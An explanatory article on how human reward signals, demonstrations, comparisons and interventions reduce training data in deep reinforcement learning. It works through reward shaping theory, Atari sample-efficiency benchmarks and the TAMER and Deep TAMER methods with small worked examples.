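# Human reward signals in deep reinforcement learning: why they save training data and how they compare with demonstrations

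## How deep reinforcement learning learns, and what a person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot's workspace, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn what the agent observes into a choice of action. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go, but an agent can need millions of attempts to find a strategy that a person could explain in a sentence.

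A person can shorten an agent's search by scoring what it does, showing it how to do the task, picking the better of two attempts, or taking the controls when something goes wrong. How much training data each kind of help saves depends on how the agent learns.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor, and a charger stands on square 5. The robot moves one square left or right at a time, and a move left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other move earns 0.

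The robot is the agent. Its state is the square it stands on, its actions are left and right, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance. One action and the observation that follows it make up one environment step, the usual unit for counting training data.

A charger reached soon should count for more than one reached late, so the agent maximises a discounted return:

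$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the charger receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If it takes two extra moves, the return falls to $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

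The Q-value of an action is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

Averaging the Q-values in a state over the policy's own choices gives the value of that state, $V^{\pi}(s)$. The advantage of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

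A half-trained robot always goes right, except on square 3, where it goes left or right with equal probability. Going right from square 3 has a Q-value of 0.9, because the robot is then one certain move from the charger. Going left has a Q-value of about 0.61, because the robot uses two moves to get back to square 3 and then faces the same random choice. The average is about 0.76, so going right has an advantage of about +0.14 and going left has one of about −0.14. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, likewise describe the advantage as an action's relative gain over the average action in that state. An agent improves by taking actions with a positive advantage more often.

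### Why learning from pixels takes so much data

Of course, the robot does not know these numbers at the start. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it keeps an estimate of the Q-value of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move to explore. After each step it shifts the estimate for the action it took towards a target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

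The Q-learning target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state $s'$. In DQN, the Atari-playing agent that Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, a neural network computes these estimates from the game screen.

Learning from a screen is harder than learning in the corridor, because the corridor has five states and an image has tens of thousands of dimensions. The network in one current Atari agent has about 39 million adjustable parameters, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026). Those parameters start out random, so the network can't yet distinguish a ball from a wall, and in the basic method it learns only from the score. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which presents an early method for training deep agents with human scores, attributes the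 need for so much data mainly to the number of parameters the agent must estimate with no prior information. An experiment in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) supports this explanation. Its agent, BBF, also learns to predict its own internal summary of future screens, which requires no reward. When the researchers removed this side task, performance dropped substantially.

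Then the agent has to find a reward. Researchers call a reward sparse when it arrives rarely, often only at the end of the task. A robot that moves at random in the five-square corridor reaches the charger after 20 steps on average. In a corridor of 21 squares, it takes 420. If every move left in the longer corridor sends the robot back to square 1, much as losing a life does in many games, the robot needs 20 moves right in a row, and the average wait for the first reward rises to about 2.1 million steps. Until then, every reward is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. The standard real example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues count among the hardest on the platform because its rewards are so sparse.

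After finding the reward once, the agent must still work out which earlier actions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. In the corridor, the first success changes only the estimate for moving right from square 4, because when the robot updated its estimates for the earlier squares, the squares ahead of them still looked worthless. The second success improves the estimate for square 3, the third improves the one for square 2, and so on. Four successes are enough here, but in a game, hundreds of steps may separate a good decision from the points it earns.

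Engineers have partial remedies. A replay buffer stores past steps so that the network can train on them repeatedly, which moves credit backwards without new experience. A multi-step target adds up several real rewards before using an estimate for the rest, so credit moves back several steps at once. With long targets the network learns quickly but settles on less accurate values, so Schwarzer and colleagues begin with ten steps and shrink to three. They also raise the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997 as training proceeds, which increases the weight of a reward 100 steps away from under 5 per cent of its face value to about 74 per cent.

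### From tens of millions of frames to two hours of play

Warnell and colleagues noted in 2017 that the first deep reinforcement learning agents needed tens of millions of video frames before they could play Atari games well. Comparisons from that period still shape the impression that human help saves data by a factor of thousands. Newer agents need far less data, even without human help.

Most of the progress shows up on a benchmark called Atari 100K. It allows an agent 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. As the agent holds each action for four frames, that makes 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. The professional tester who supplied the human scores had about two hours of practice, so the allowance is roughly equal. Results come as human-normalised scores:

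$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches the human reference. A few easy games produce enormous scores, so researchers often report the interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of all runs) alongside the ordinary mean and the median.

By this measure, BBF needed two hours of play to roughly match what DQN achieved in 256 hours, or about 55 million frames. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, went further with an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to search possible futures before each move. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the state of the art, and presented EMERALD, an agent that needs less computation and does without the search. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From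 Observations to Events*, trained their agent, EASimulus, entirely on imagined play inside a learned model that also predicts which parts of the scene will change. Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged the estimates of five BBF networks.

| Agent | Source | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above human, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Wang and colleagues | 2.43 | 1.29 | not given | 15 |
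| EMERALD | *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* | 1.34 | 0.51 | not given | 11 |
| EASimulus | Peng and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 12 |
| MeanQ-BBF | Feigenbaum and colleagues | not given | not given | 0.96 | not given |

On a typical game from this set, an agent without human help now needs about 100,000 steps, or under two hours of play, to reach the level of a person with the same practice. Peng and colleagues call their mean score a record among agents that learn a model of the game, but they left search methods out of the comparison, and EfficientZero V2 has a higher mean and median. The gains also took more computing time. The five-network agent used about eight times the GPU-hours of a single BBF, which scored 0.84 under the same settings. Making one network five times larger gave a score of 0.72, lower than either.

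These averages obscure very low scores in some games. EfficientZero V2 scores 0 in Freeway, where a random player also scores 0. In Private Eye it scores 99.8, against 69,571 for the human, and no agent in the comparison by Peng and colleagues scores above 115. The 26 games are also relatively easy. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that they require no advanced exploration or memory, and when Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on the 29 Atari games outside the set, they found them significantly harder. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which takes on ten challenging games, the main runs still lasted 200 million frames each, or more than 900 hours of play. Less training might have been enough for some of the games, but two hours presumably would not have been.

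Another way to save steps now is to start from a model that has already learned a great deal. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with several kinds of program on unfamiliar grid games whose rules the player had to discover. Large reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they act, needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Deep reinforcement learning agents, including EfficientZero V2, needed orders of magnitude more. The comparison is not quite even, because the language models received the game state as text, along with some general hints about games of this type.

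In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and had it write the policy as an ordinary program, with no training on the task. On DoorKey, a small grid puzzle that gives a reward only at the end, the coding agent reached 80 per cent success after 1,789 steps. DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns a model of its environment, took 400,000 steps, and DQN did not reach that level in 10 million. A version of the coding agent without access to the source code also solved all four of the puzzles of this kind on which it was tested. The saving was much smaller on BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task that needs fine continuous control, where the coding agent took about 530,000 steps and a conventional method took 633,000.

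None of this involves pixels, and playing fast from the screen is still a different problem. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents each trained on a single game ranked first on 14 of 16 games, ahead of the vision-language models. The baseline that human help has to beat therefore depends on the task. It is a couple of thousand steps where the task is easy to put into symbols, and about 100,000 steps on ordinary Atari games. A person has most to offer where the reward is sparse and the input is a screen, because the baseline there is much easier to beat.

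### The agent's steps and the person's minutes

Training with human help takes both environment steps, which measure the agent's experience, and human time, which is the minutes or hours a person spends scoring, demonstrating, comparing or correcting. Published comparisons often report only the measure that makes the method look better. An agent is sample-efficient if it needs few environment steps to reach a given level of performance, however much human time it takes.

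An agent can take more simulator steps without using more human time, because a simulator can run without anyone watching. Warnell and colleagues trained an agent to play Atari Bowling with 15 minutes of human scores and a few thousand steps of interaction. They contrast this with the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, in which a person occasionally compares two clips of behaviour while the agent practises in the background. That method took on the order of 10 million simulator steps, but these used computer time rather than human time because the agent was practising against a reward model, a network that predicts the person's judgments. When a person scores live, the agent can only go as fast as someone can watch, and every extra step takes more human time.

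Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. The agent need not take any steps in the environment, but someone has to make the recordings. Reward shaping, which adds extra reward along the way, may take a person only an hour of programming.

How much it matters to save training steps depends on the task. Running ten million steps is easy in an Atari simulator but would be impractical on a physical robot, and Wang and colleagues cite a controller for turning objects in a robot hand that needed nearly 100 million. Warnell and colleagues trained part of the Bowling agent's network on screens from random play in a simulator before anyone scored the agent, and the few thousand steps do not include those screens. Bowling is also not one of the 26 games in Atari 100K, so its few thousand steps can be compared only loosely with that benchmark's 100,000.

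### Four kinds of human input

Scalar feedback is a number, or just a good or bad signal, that a person gives while watching the agent act. The person must pay steady attention, react quickly and have a sense of what good behaviour looks like, but does not have to be able to do the task.

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, including the actions they take. The person must be able to do the task well enough to be worth copying, using controls that correspond to the agent's.

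In a comparison, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The person must be able to tell them apart, but does not need to perform the task or score either one.

In an intervention, a person takes control while the agent is acting, then hands it back. The person must watch the agent, notice trouble in time and have the skill to get the agent out of it.

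## Why a person's signal saves training data

A person watching the robot in the corridor knows before its first move that it should get to the charger, but the robot can only find this out by reaching it. Warnell and colleagues treat a trainer's understanding of the task as prior information, which a network with random parameters lacks. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who usually can't perform as well as a professional athlete but whose comments still help the athlete.

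A person can also respond straight away. This makes credit assignment easier, because a live score usually refers to the last few seconds. Warnell and colleagues apply each score to whatever the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

A person's quick response gets much of its value from taking into account what is likely to happen next. When the robot moves right from square 1, it gains nothing yet, but a person can see where the move leads and call it good. The score therefore includes an estimate of future reward, which Q-learning would otherwise have to carry back from the charger one square at a time. Warnell and colleagues built their agent around this idea. It predicts how the person would score each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted score, without planning ahead.

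Human input also changes what the agent experiences next. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CueLearner*, using a billiards simulation in which most shots earn no reward. They trained a network on 500 to 1,000 directional corrections, such as "more to the left", and let it adjust the agent's shots in every second episode so that the agent had more useful shots to learn from. The agent needed about a third fewer training steps than one without guidance, and did better than one guided by a simple rule such as hitting the closest ball. Good/bad scores needed five times as many labels to give the same speed-up. A program stood in for the person in these runs and was presumably more consistent than a person would have been.

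### Ten steps with four choices

A small task shows how much training data a person's signal can save. The task has 10 steps, with 4 possible actions at each. Only one action per step is right, a wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the tenth right action.

An agent that picks actions at random has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing correctly at each step, so it needs $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 attempts on average to get its first reward. Most attempts end after an action or two, so this takes about 1.4 million environment steps in all. Every failed attempt gets the same reward of zero, so the agent learns nothing until it first succeeds.

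Suppose a person now marks each new action right or wrong, and the agent remembers the marks. The right action is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth that the agent tries, so the agent makes an average of 1.5 wrong choices per step. Over 10 steps, that means an average of 15 failed attempts before the agent succeeds on the next one. The person gives 1, 2 or 3 marks per step, because after three wrong actions the fourth must be right. That averages 2.25 marks per step, or 22.5 in total.

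After one demonstration of 10 actions, the agent can succeed on its first attempt. Comparisons require more from the person. There are $4^{10} = 2^{20}$ possible sequences of actions, and each answer to "which of these two is better?" can at best rule out half of those that remain, so the person must make at least 20 comparisons, and more if some pairs are uninformative.

| Average for the 10-step task | 2 actions per step | 4 actions per step |
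|---|---|---|
| Random search: attempts | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Random search: environment steps | 2,046 | 1,398,100 |
| Right/wrong marks: attempts | 6 | 16 |
| Right/wrong marks: environment steps | 37.5 | 92.5 |
| Right/wrong marks: marks given | 10 | 22.5 |
| Demonstration: actions shown | 10 | 10 |
| Comparisons: minimum number | 10 | 20 |

With two actions per step, random search needs about a thousandth as much data as with four, so the person's help saves correspondingly less. The three kinds of help also require about the same number of human responses, because ruling out one of two actions reveals the other. Showing the correct action is more useful when there are more alternatives to rule out.

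These figures assume that the person makes no mistakes and the learner never forgets. A person who gets one mark in twenty wrong would have less than a one-in-three chance of completing the task without a mistake. A neural network that learns from pixels also needs many examples to learn what a small table could store after one.

The comparison also favors the person by assuming that the agent learns nothing from an attempt ending early. A wrong action ends the attempt, so an agent that treated an early ending as a bad result could find the path in the same 16 attempts without help. Basic Q-learning misses this clue because the reward is zero either way. The clue disappears if every attempt runs for all 10 steps and each wrong action leads to new states that look just as promising as the right ones. An agent without help that never repeats a sequence then needs about 524,000 attempts on average.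 With a person's marks, it still needs 16, provided that it starts again after each bad mark. The person's advantage is therefore largest where the environment gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### From the example to general results

Whitehead (1991) analysed a broad class of such problems, in which every action takes the agent closer to the goal, takes it further away or leaves the distance unchanged. If a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the search time for untrained Q-learning grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal. Even at odds of 55 to 45, the search becomes unmanageable almost immediately. With a critic who marks actions right or wrong, the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states. If the critic marks only one action in ten, this limit is ten times higher but still proportional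 to the number of states.

Whitehead also noticed that a score arrives after the agent has moved to another state, too late to help with the move it judges. If the agent can undo the move or start again, the search time depends only on the length of the best path, however many states lie off it. Watching a skilled performer brings the same benefit if the agent can start over. Whitehead expected neural networks to need less backtracking because they apply what they learn in one state to similar states. This generalization is probably a large part of why human scores are useful in deep reinforcement learning, though it also spreads the effects of mistaken scores.

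Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, proved a similar result for language models that reason in steps. On a hard problem with $H$ steps, learning from the final answer alone takes at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples. If the model also gets credit for the steps before its first error, about $H$ samples are enough. For a 30-step problem, leaving out constants and logarithms, these come to about 36 million samples and 30 samples. Of the 3,000 wrong answers they examined, 88 per cent contained at least one correct step before the first error, so there is usually something to credit.

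Learning from a late reward does not always take this many samples. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that uses only the total reward at the end of each episode, and proved that the number of samples it needs grows with the cube of the episode's length. The number also grows with the task's coverability coefficient, which is small when a single mix of experience can represent everything the agent's policies might lead to. This coefficient is below 10 in the first version of the 10-step task, but about a million in the version without early endings, because every sequence of actions there leads somewhere different. Chen and colleagues extended the guarantee to comparisons between whole attempts. They also showed that even a two-step task can require exponentially more samples with end-only reward than with step-by-step reward.

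### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Scores along the way can also teach the wrong thing, as when a bonus for every move towards the goal makes it profitable to go back and forth for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that avoids this. It starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that represents how promising each state is. On a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus:

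$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gives up the potential of the state it leaves and collects the discounted potential of the state it enters. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did on the way. The same sum from any later state gives the new Q-values:

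$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their ranking from best to worst stays the same. Klassen (2016) notes in a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that this equation holds for every policy. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is therefore also nearly optimal for the original one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward guarantees that the best policy stays the same. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. This extension matters for human input because people revise their opinion of what is promising as they watch.

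### Why one step of foresight can be enough

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, $V^*(s)$. In a task without chance, the shaped reward is then

$$r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

The shaped reward equals the action's advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward behaves perfectly. If the task involves chance, only the average shaped reward equals the advantage, because any single reward also includes luck.

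In the five-square corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, squares 1 to 4 have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With these values as potentials, every move right earns exactly 0, including the last one, and every move left earns between −0.07 and −0.19. The robot can therefore compare the two moves after trying each once, without waiting for the charger's reward to spread back through its value estimates for the corridor.

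Writing down $V^*$ exactly would require having already solved the task, but a rough estimate is much easier to produce. For a grid in which each move succeeds about 80 per cent of the time, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Writing this potential requires some idea of the distance but no knowledge of how to control the agent. A person who calls a move good because it seems to lead toward the goal is supplying a similar estimate, one action at a time.

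The same equation helps explain how a single human judgment of a long text can train a language model on every word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model typically receives one reward, from a model of human preferences, at the end of an answer. The language model also learns to estimate values throughout the answer, and the resulting advantages give each word its own signal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the advantage as "essentially a shaped reward".

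Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that an agent that starts with the potentials as its Q-values and receives no shaping bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts from zero and receives them. In this sense, shaping gives the agent prior knowledge. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this proof covers agents that store their values in a table.

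Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the saving from even a good potential also depends on how the bonuses compare with the agent's initial estimates. Suppose someone lowers the potentials of squares 1 to 4 in the corridor by 1 and leaves the charger's at 0. Moving left into the wall on square 1 now earns about +0.03. The untried move right still has an estimate of 0, so the robot keeps walking into the wall until it happens to explore. The theorem still holds, and the robot will eventually learn the correct policy, but the bonus delays this.

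### How much a good hint saves

The theorem guarantees that shaping is safe, but it doesn't prove that shaping helps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, found only partial theories of the benefit. The earliest, by Laud and DeJong in 2003, uses the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. If the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the size of the whole task. In the 10-step task, a person's marks shorten the horizon from 10 decisions to 1.

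Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, gave a more exact account. They assume that someone supplies a rough value $\widetilde{V}(s)$ for each state, and that the true value is at most $\beta$ times the rough one. Their agent explores using a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It scales this bonus by the rough values, so that it explores unpromising states less, and caps its own estimate of each state's value at $\beta\widetilde{V}(s)$. If an action looks worse than the best route even with values at this cap, the agent soon stops taking it and no longer explores states it can reach only through that action.

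They measure the benefit by regret, the total return that the agent loses over $T$ attempts compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their upper bound is

$$H\,\beta\,\widetilde{V}_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per attempt, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states that the hint could not rule out. Without the hint, the bound includes every state. The number of attempts needed to reach a given average loss is proportional to the number of states that remain, so by this bound a hint that rules out half the maze halves the training.

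In the simulations, the hint made learning much faster when the agent started in the middle of a long maze corridor with the goal on one side, because it kept the agent away from the useless half. The gain was much smaller when the agent started at one end and could only move towards the goal. Setting $\beta$ to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in corridors with only one route to the goal.

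This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it can't be used to predict results on Atari, because the mazes were small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state and the hints went into a specialised exploration algorithm. The theory also assumes that the hint is already available. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) aims to learn the rough values instead, so that nobody would have to supply them.

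### Getting the same signal without a person

These proofs apply to any hints that are prompt and well informed, whether or not they come from a human. Several other sources are cheaper than a person.

An agent can also save training data without a person's help through curiosity, a bonus it gives itself for reaching unfamiliar states. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyzes a chain of states whose size depends on two lengths. When both are 20, an agent that learns from the task reward alone needs at least 1,048,575 samples on average. It needs 840 with a curiosity bonus, and at most 42 with both the bonus and a shaping reward that it learns for itself. Human help could therefore save very few additional samples in this example.

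Curiosity works well here because there are few states to explore. As Gupta and colleagues point out, even the best general-purpose exploration must visit every state in the worst case, since the reward could be anywhere. In the version of the 10-step task without early endings, every wrong turn leads to a new state, and a curious agent would investigate them all, while a person knows which ones to ignore.

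A programmer can also write a dense reward by hand. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested live human scoring in *GUIDE* and treated a reward engineered by experts as the upper bound on what human scoring could achieve, because the engineered reward had no noise or delay. If someone can write such a reward in an afternoon, it makes little sense to have people score thousands of actions. But the program must be able to measure progress, which is easy in a simulator and often hard with a camera in a real kitchen.

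Some agents can derive a dense reward from their own results. The method in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour in successful attempts from its behaviour in failed ones, then rewards the agent for behaviour typical of success. It requires no human engineering and provably keeps the best policy, but it needs some successes to learn from, and an untrained agent has none at the 10-step task.

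An agent's initial success rate may matter more than the source of its dense reward. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training video-generating models on puzzles with a reward only for complete success. On mazes, the model's success rate rose from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent after 1,000 training steps. On the puzzle FlowFree, it rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. For the harder puzzles, a program calculated partial credit for intermediate features of a solution, which gave the model something to learn from. Likewise, in the 10-step task, an agent that has already learned to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time completes all 10 steps in about 35 per cent of attempts and needs fewer than three attempts on average to get its first reward. The case for human scoring is therefore much weaker when the agent starts from a capable pretrained model.

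The most direct substitute for a person's reward signal is an AI model that assesses the robot's progress. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to estimate how much progress a robot had made between two images of a task. With these estimates as a dense reward, robots improved from about 30 to about 90 per cent success on four real tasks within 200 attempts. When people also stepped in to guide the robot, it learned about 50 per cent more efficiently, and success reached up to 100 per cent. The model itself also depended on human effort, since its training data included more than 3,000 hours of video of people.

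General-purpose models are useful for coarse judgments but less suited to scoring every step. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), their scores can jump from one moment to the next even when the robot has hardly moved. Small inconsistencies can send the agent exploring in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI judges of written reasoning, whose scores are noisy and often biased. They use the judge only to locate the first mistake, then reward the steps before it. On several reasoning benchmarks, this worked better than rewarding final answers alone or using the judge's output as earlier methods did.

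Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, compared AI and human judges that gave one score to each complete attempt. None of the 22 existing models they tested was reliable across all the robot tasks, so they trained their own. On a real robot, training with the new judge led to more success than training with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robots. The new judge substantially narrowed the gap to training with human rewards, but did not close it. In their simulations, robots trained by more accurate judges tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.83. Stronger models have been released since the comparison was published in January 2026, so the gap may well be smaller now.

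## The case for scoring behaviour as it happens

Some systems train an agent by having a person score its behaviour live, pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the best-known of these, *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They argued that scoring an agent takes less skill than demonstrating a task or giving useful advice. Someone who can't fly a simulated helicopter can still see that it is about to tip over. An onlooker can tell whether a robot picked up a cup, even if the robot has too many joints for a person to steer with a simple controller. Trainers also often know that an agent did badly without knowing why, so they can score it even when they have no advice to give.

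Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) wrote in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that, besides speeding up learning, human feedback lets the user decide what counts as correct behaviour, so nobody has to write a reward function first. Warnell and colleagues later reported that their agent learned within minutes on hardware such as a consumer laptop.

### How TAMER learns from a key press

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has a function in mind, $H(s,a)$, which gives a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent has no access to this function, so it builds an estimate, $\hat{H}(s,a)$, from the scores it receives. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out the loop:

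1. The agent describes each available action in the current state by a list of numbers, its features $f_i(s,a)$.
2. It predicts the trainer's score for each action as a weighted sum of the features, $\hat{H}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. When the trainer gives a score $h$, the agent works out how far off its prediction was, $h - \hat{H}(s,a)$.
4. It corrects each weight in proportion to that error, using a small step size $\alpha$:

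$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\left[h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right] f_i(s,a)$$

This is ordinary regression, which fits a formula to examples. If the trainer gives no score, the agent makes no correction, because the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

Suppose the robot in the corridor has two features, one for moving left and one for moving right, and both weights start at 0. It happens to move left, and the trainer gives −1. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for left drops to −0.5. The prediction for right is still 0, so the robot now moves right on every square and reaches the charger. One key press is enough because the two features ignore which square the robot is on. If each square had its own features, the trainer might have to correct the robot on every square.

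The robot also explored without random moves. When a bad score ranked one action below the other, the robot tried the alternative. Knox and Stone found that this was enough exploration for the tasks they tested. This method would fail if the best action were one the trainer did not know about.

TAMER chooses the action with the highest immediate score and relies on the trainer to consider later consequences. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare $H$ to the Q-value of the policy the trainer has in mind in their 2021 survey. Other researchers interpret the same key press differently. COACH, for example, treats it as an advantage.

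TAMER also ignores the task's own reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classes it as reward replacement. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem does not apply, because there is no original reward whose best policy the scores could preserve. If the trainer misunderstands the task, the agent learns the wrong task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF, because both fit a model to human judgments and use it to choose behaviour.

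### Tetris in three games

Nine people, four of whom had no background in computer science, trained agents to play Tetris. The agent chose where each falling piece should land, using 22 features designed by programmers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. After two practice runs, each trainer started a new agent. According to Knox and Stone's instructions to the trainers, practice took about 10 minutes and the real session about 15.

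By their third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest self-taught program that Knox and Stone found needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But programs that searched directly for a good policy eventually did far better. One cleared no lines in its first 500 games but 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. Most of the human trainers stopped scoring by the fifth game because they thought their agents could not improve further. Knox and Stone attributed this limit mainly to the fixed step size in the agents' update rule, not to their weighted sum, since some of the much stronger programs used the same kind of sum.

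In Tetris, the trainers had over a second to react to each move. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone spread each score over several recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. They gave no credit to actions less than 0.2 seconds old, because people cannot react that fast. They tested this on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up the speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and each score covered the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, or about three actions.

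The results were less dramatic than in Tetris. Knox and Stone compared agents trained by 19 people against an agent that learned alone using Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, tuned to do well over 20 attempts. The human-trained agents were ahead for the first five attempts and about level after that. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, and those with the five worst fell somewhat behind. Knox and Stone concluded that human scoring gets an agent to a good policy quickly, but a well-tuned agent learning alone reaches a better one after many more trials.

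### What Deep TAMER adds

A weighted sum of 22 features works when programmers know which features matter, but for a raw game screen they would need thousands. Warnell and colleagues kept TAMER's basic loop, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, and made changes that let the network learn from a few hundred scores.

Warnell and colleagues first shrank the input. The agent receives the two most recent images from the game, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. An encoder network compresses these to 100. To train the encoder, they paired it with a decoder that reconstructs the images from the 100 numbers, and adjusted both until the copies were close to the originals. This step needs no human scores, only many game images, which they collected by letting an agent play at random in a simulator. They then froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters. This left only about 2,000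 parameters to learn from the trainer, in two layers of 16 units and one output per action.

The second change concerns which moments a score applies to. For an action that lasted from time $t^s$ to $t^e$ and a score $h$ that arrived at time $t^f$, the network minimises a weighted loss:

$$\ell = w\left[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\right]^2, \qquad w = \Pr\left(t^f - t^e \le D \le t^f - t^s\right)$$

Here $D$ is the trainer's reaction time, and the weight $w$ is the probability that the trainer was scoring this action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. At the game's rate of about 20 steps a second, each score therefore applies to about 76 recent steps, each with a weight of about 0.013.

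A good score for a strike also rewards dozens of frames in which the ball was simply rolling, but those frames come before bad scores too, so their predictions end up near the average. Frames showing a well-aimed throw come mostly before good scores, so their predictions end up above average.

TAMER compared the trainer's score with the weighted sum of its predictions for the whole window. If a score of 1 covers two actions equally, predictions of 2 and 0 give no error in TAMER, because their average is 1. Deep TAMER instead pulls both predictions towards 1. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what people mean when they score, but they did not test this change separately from the others.

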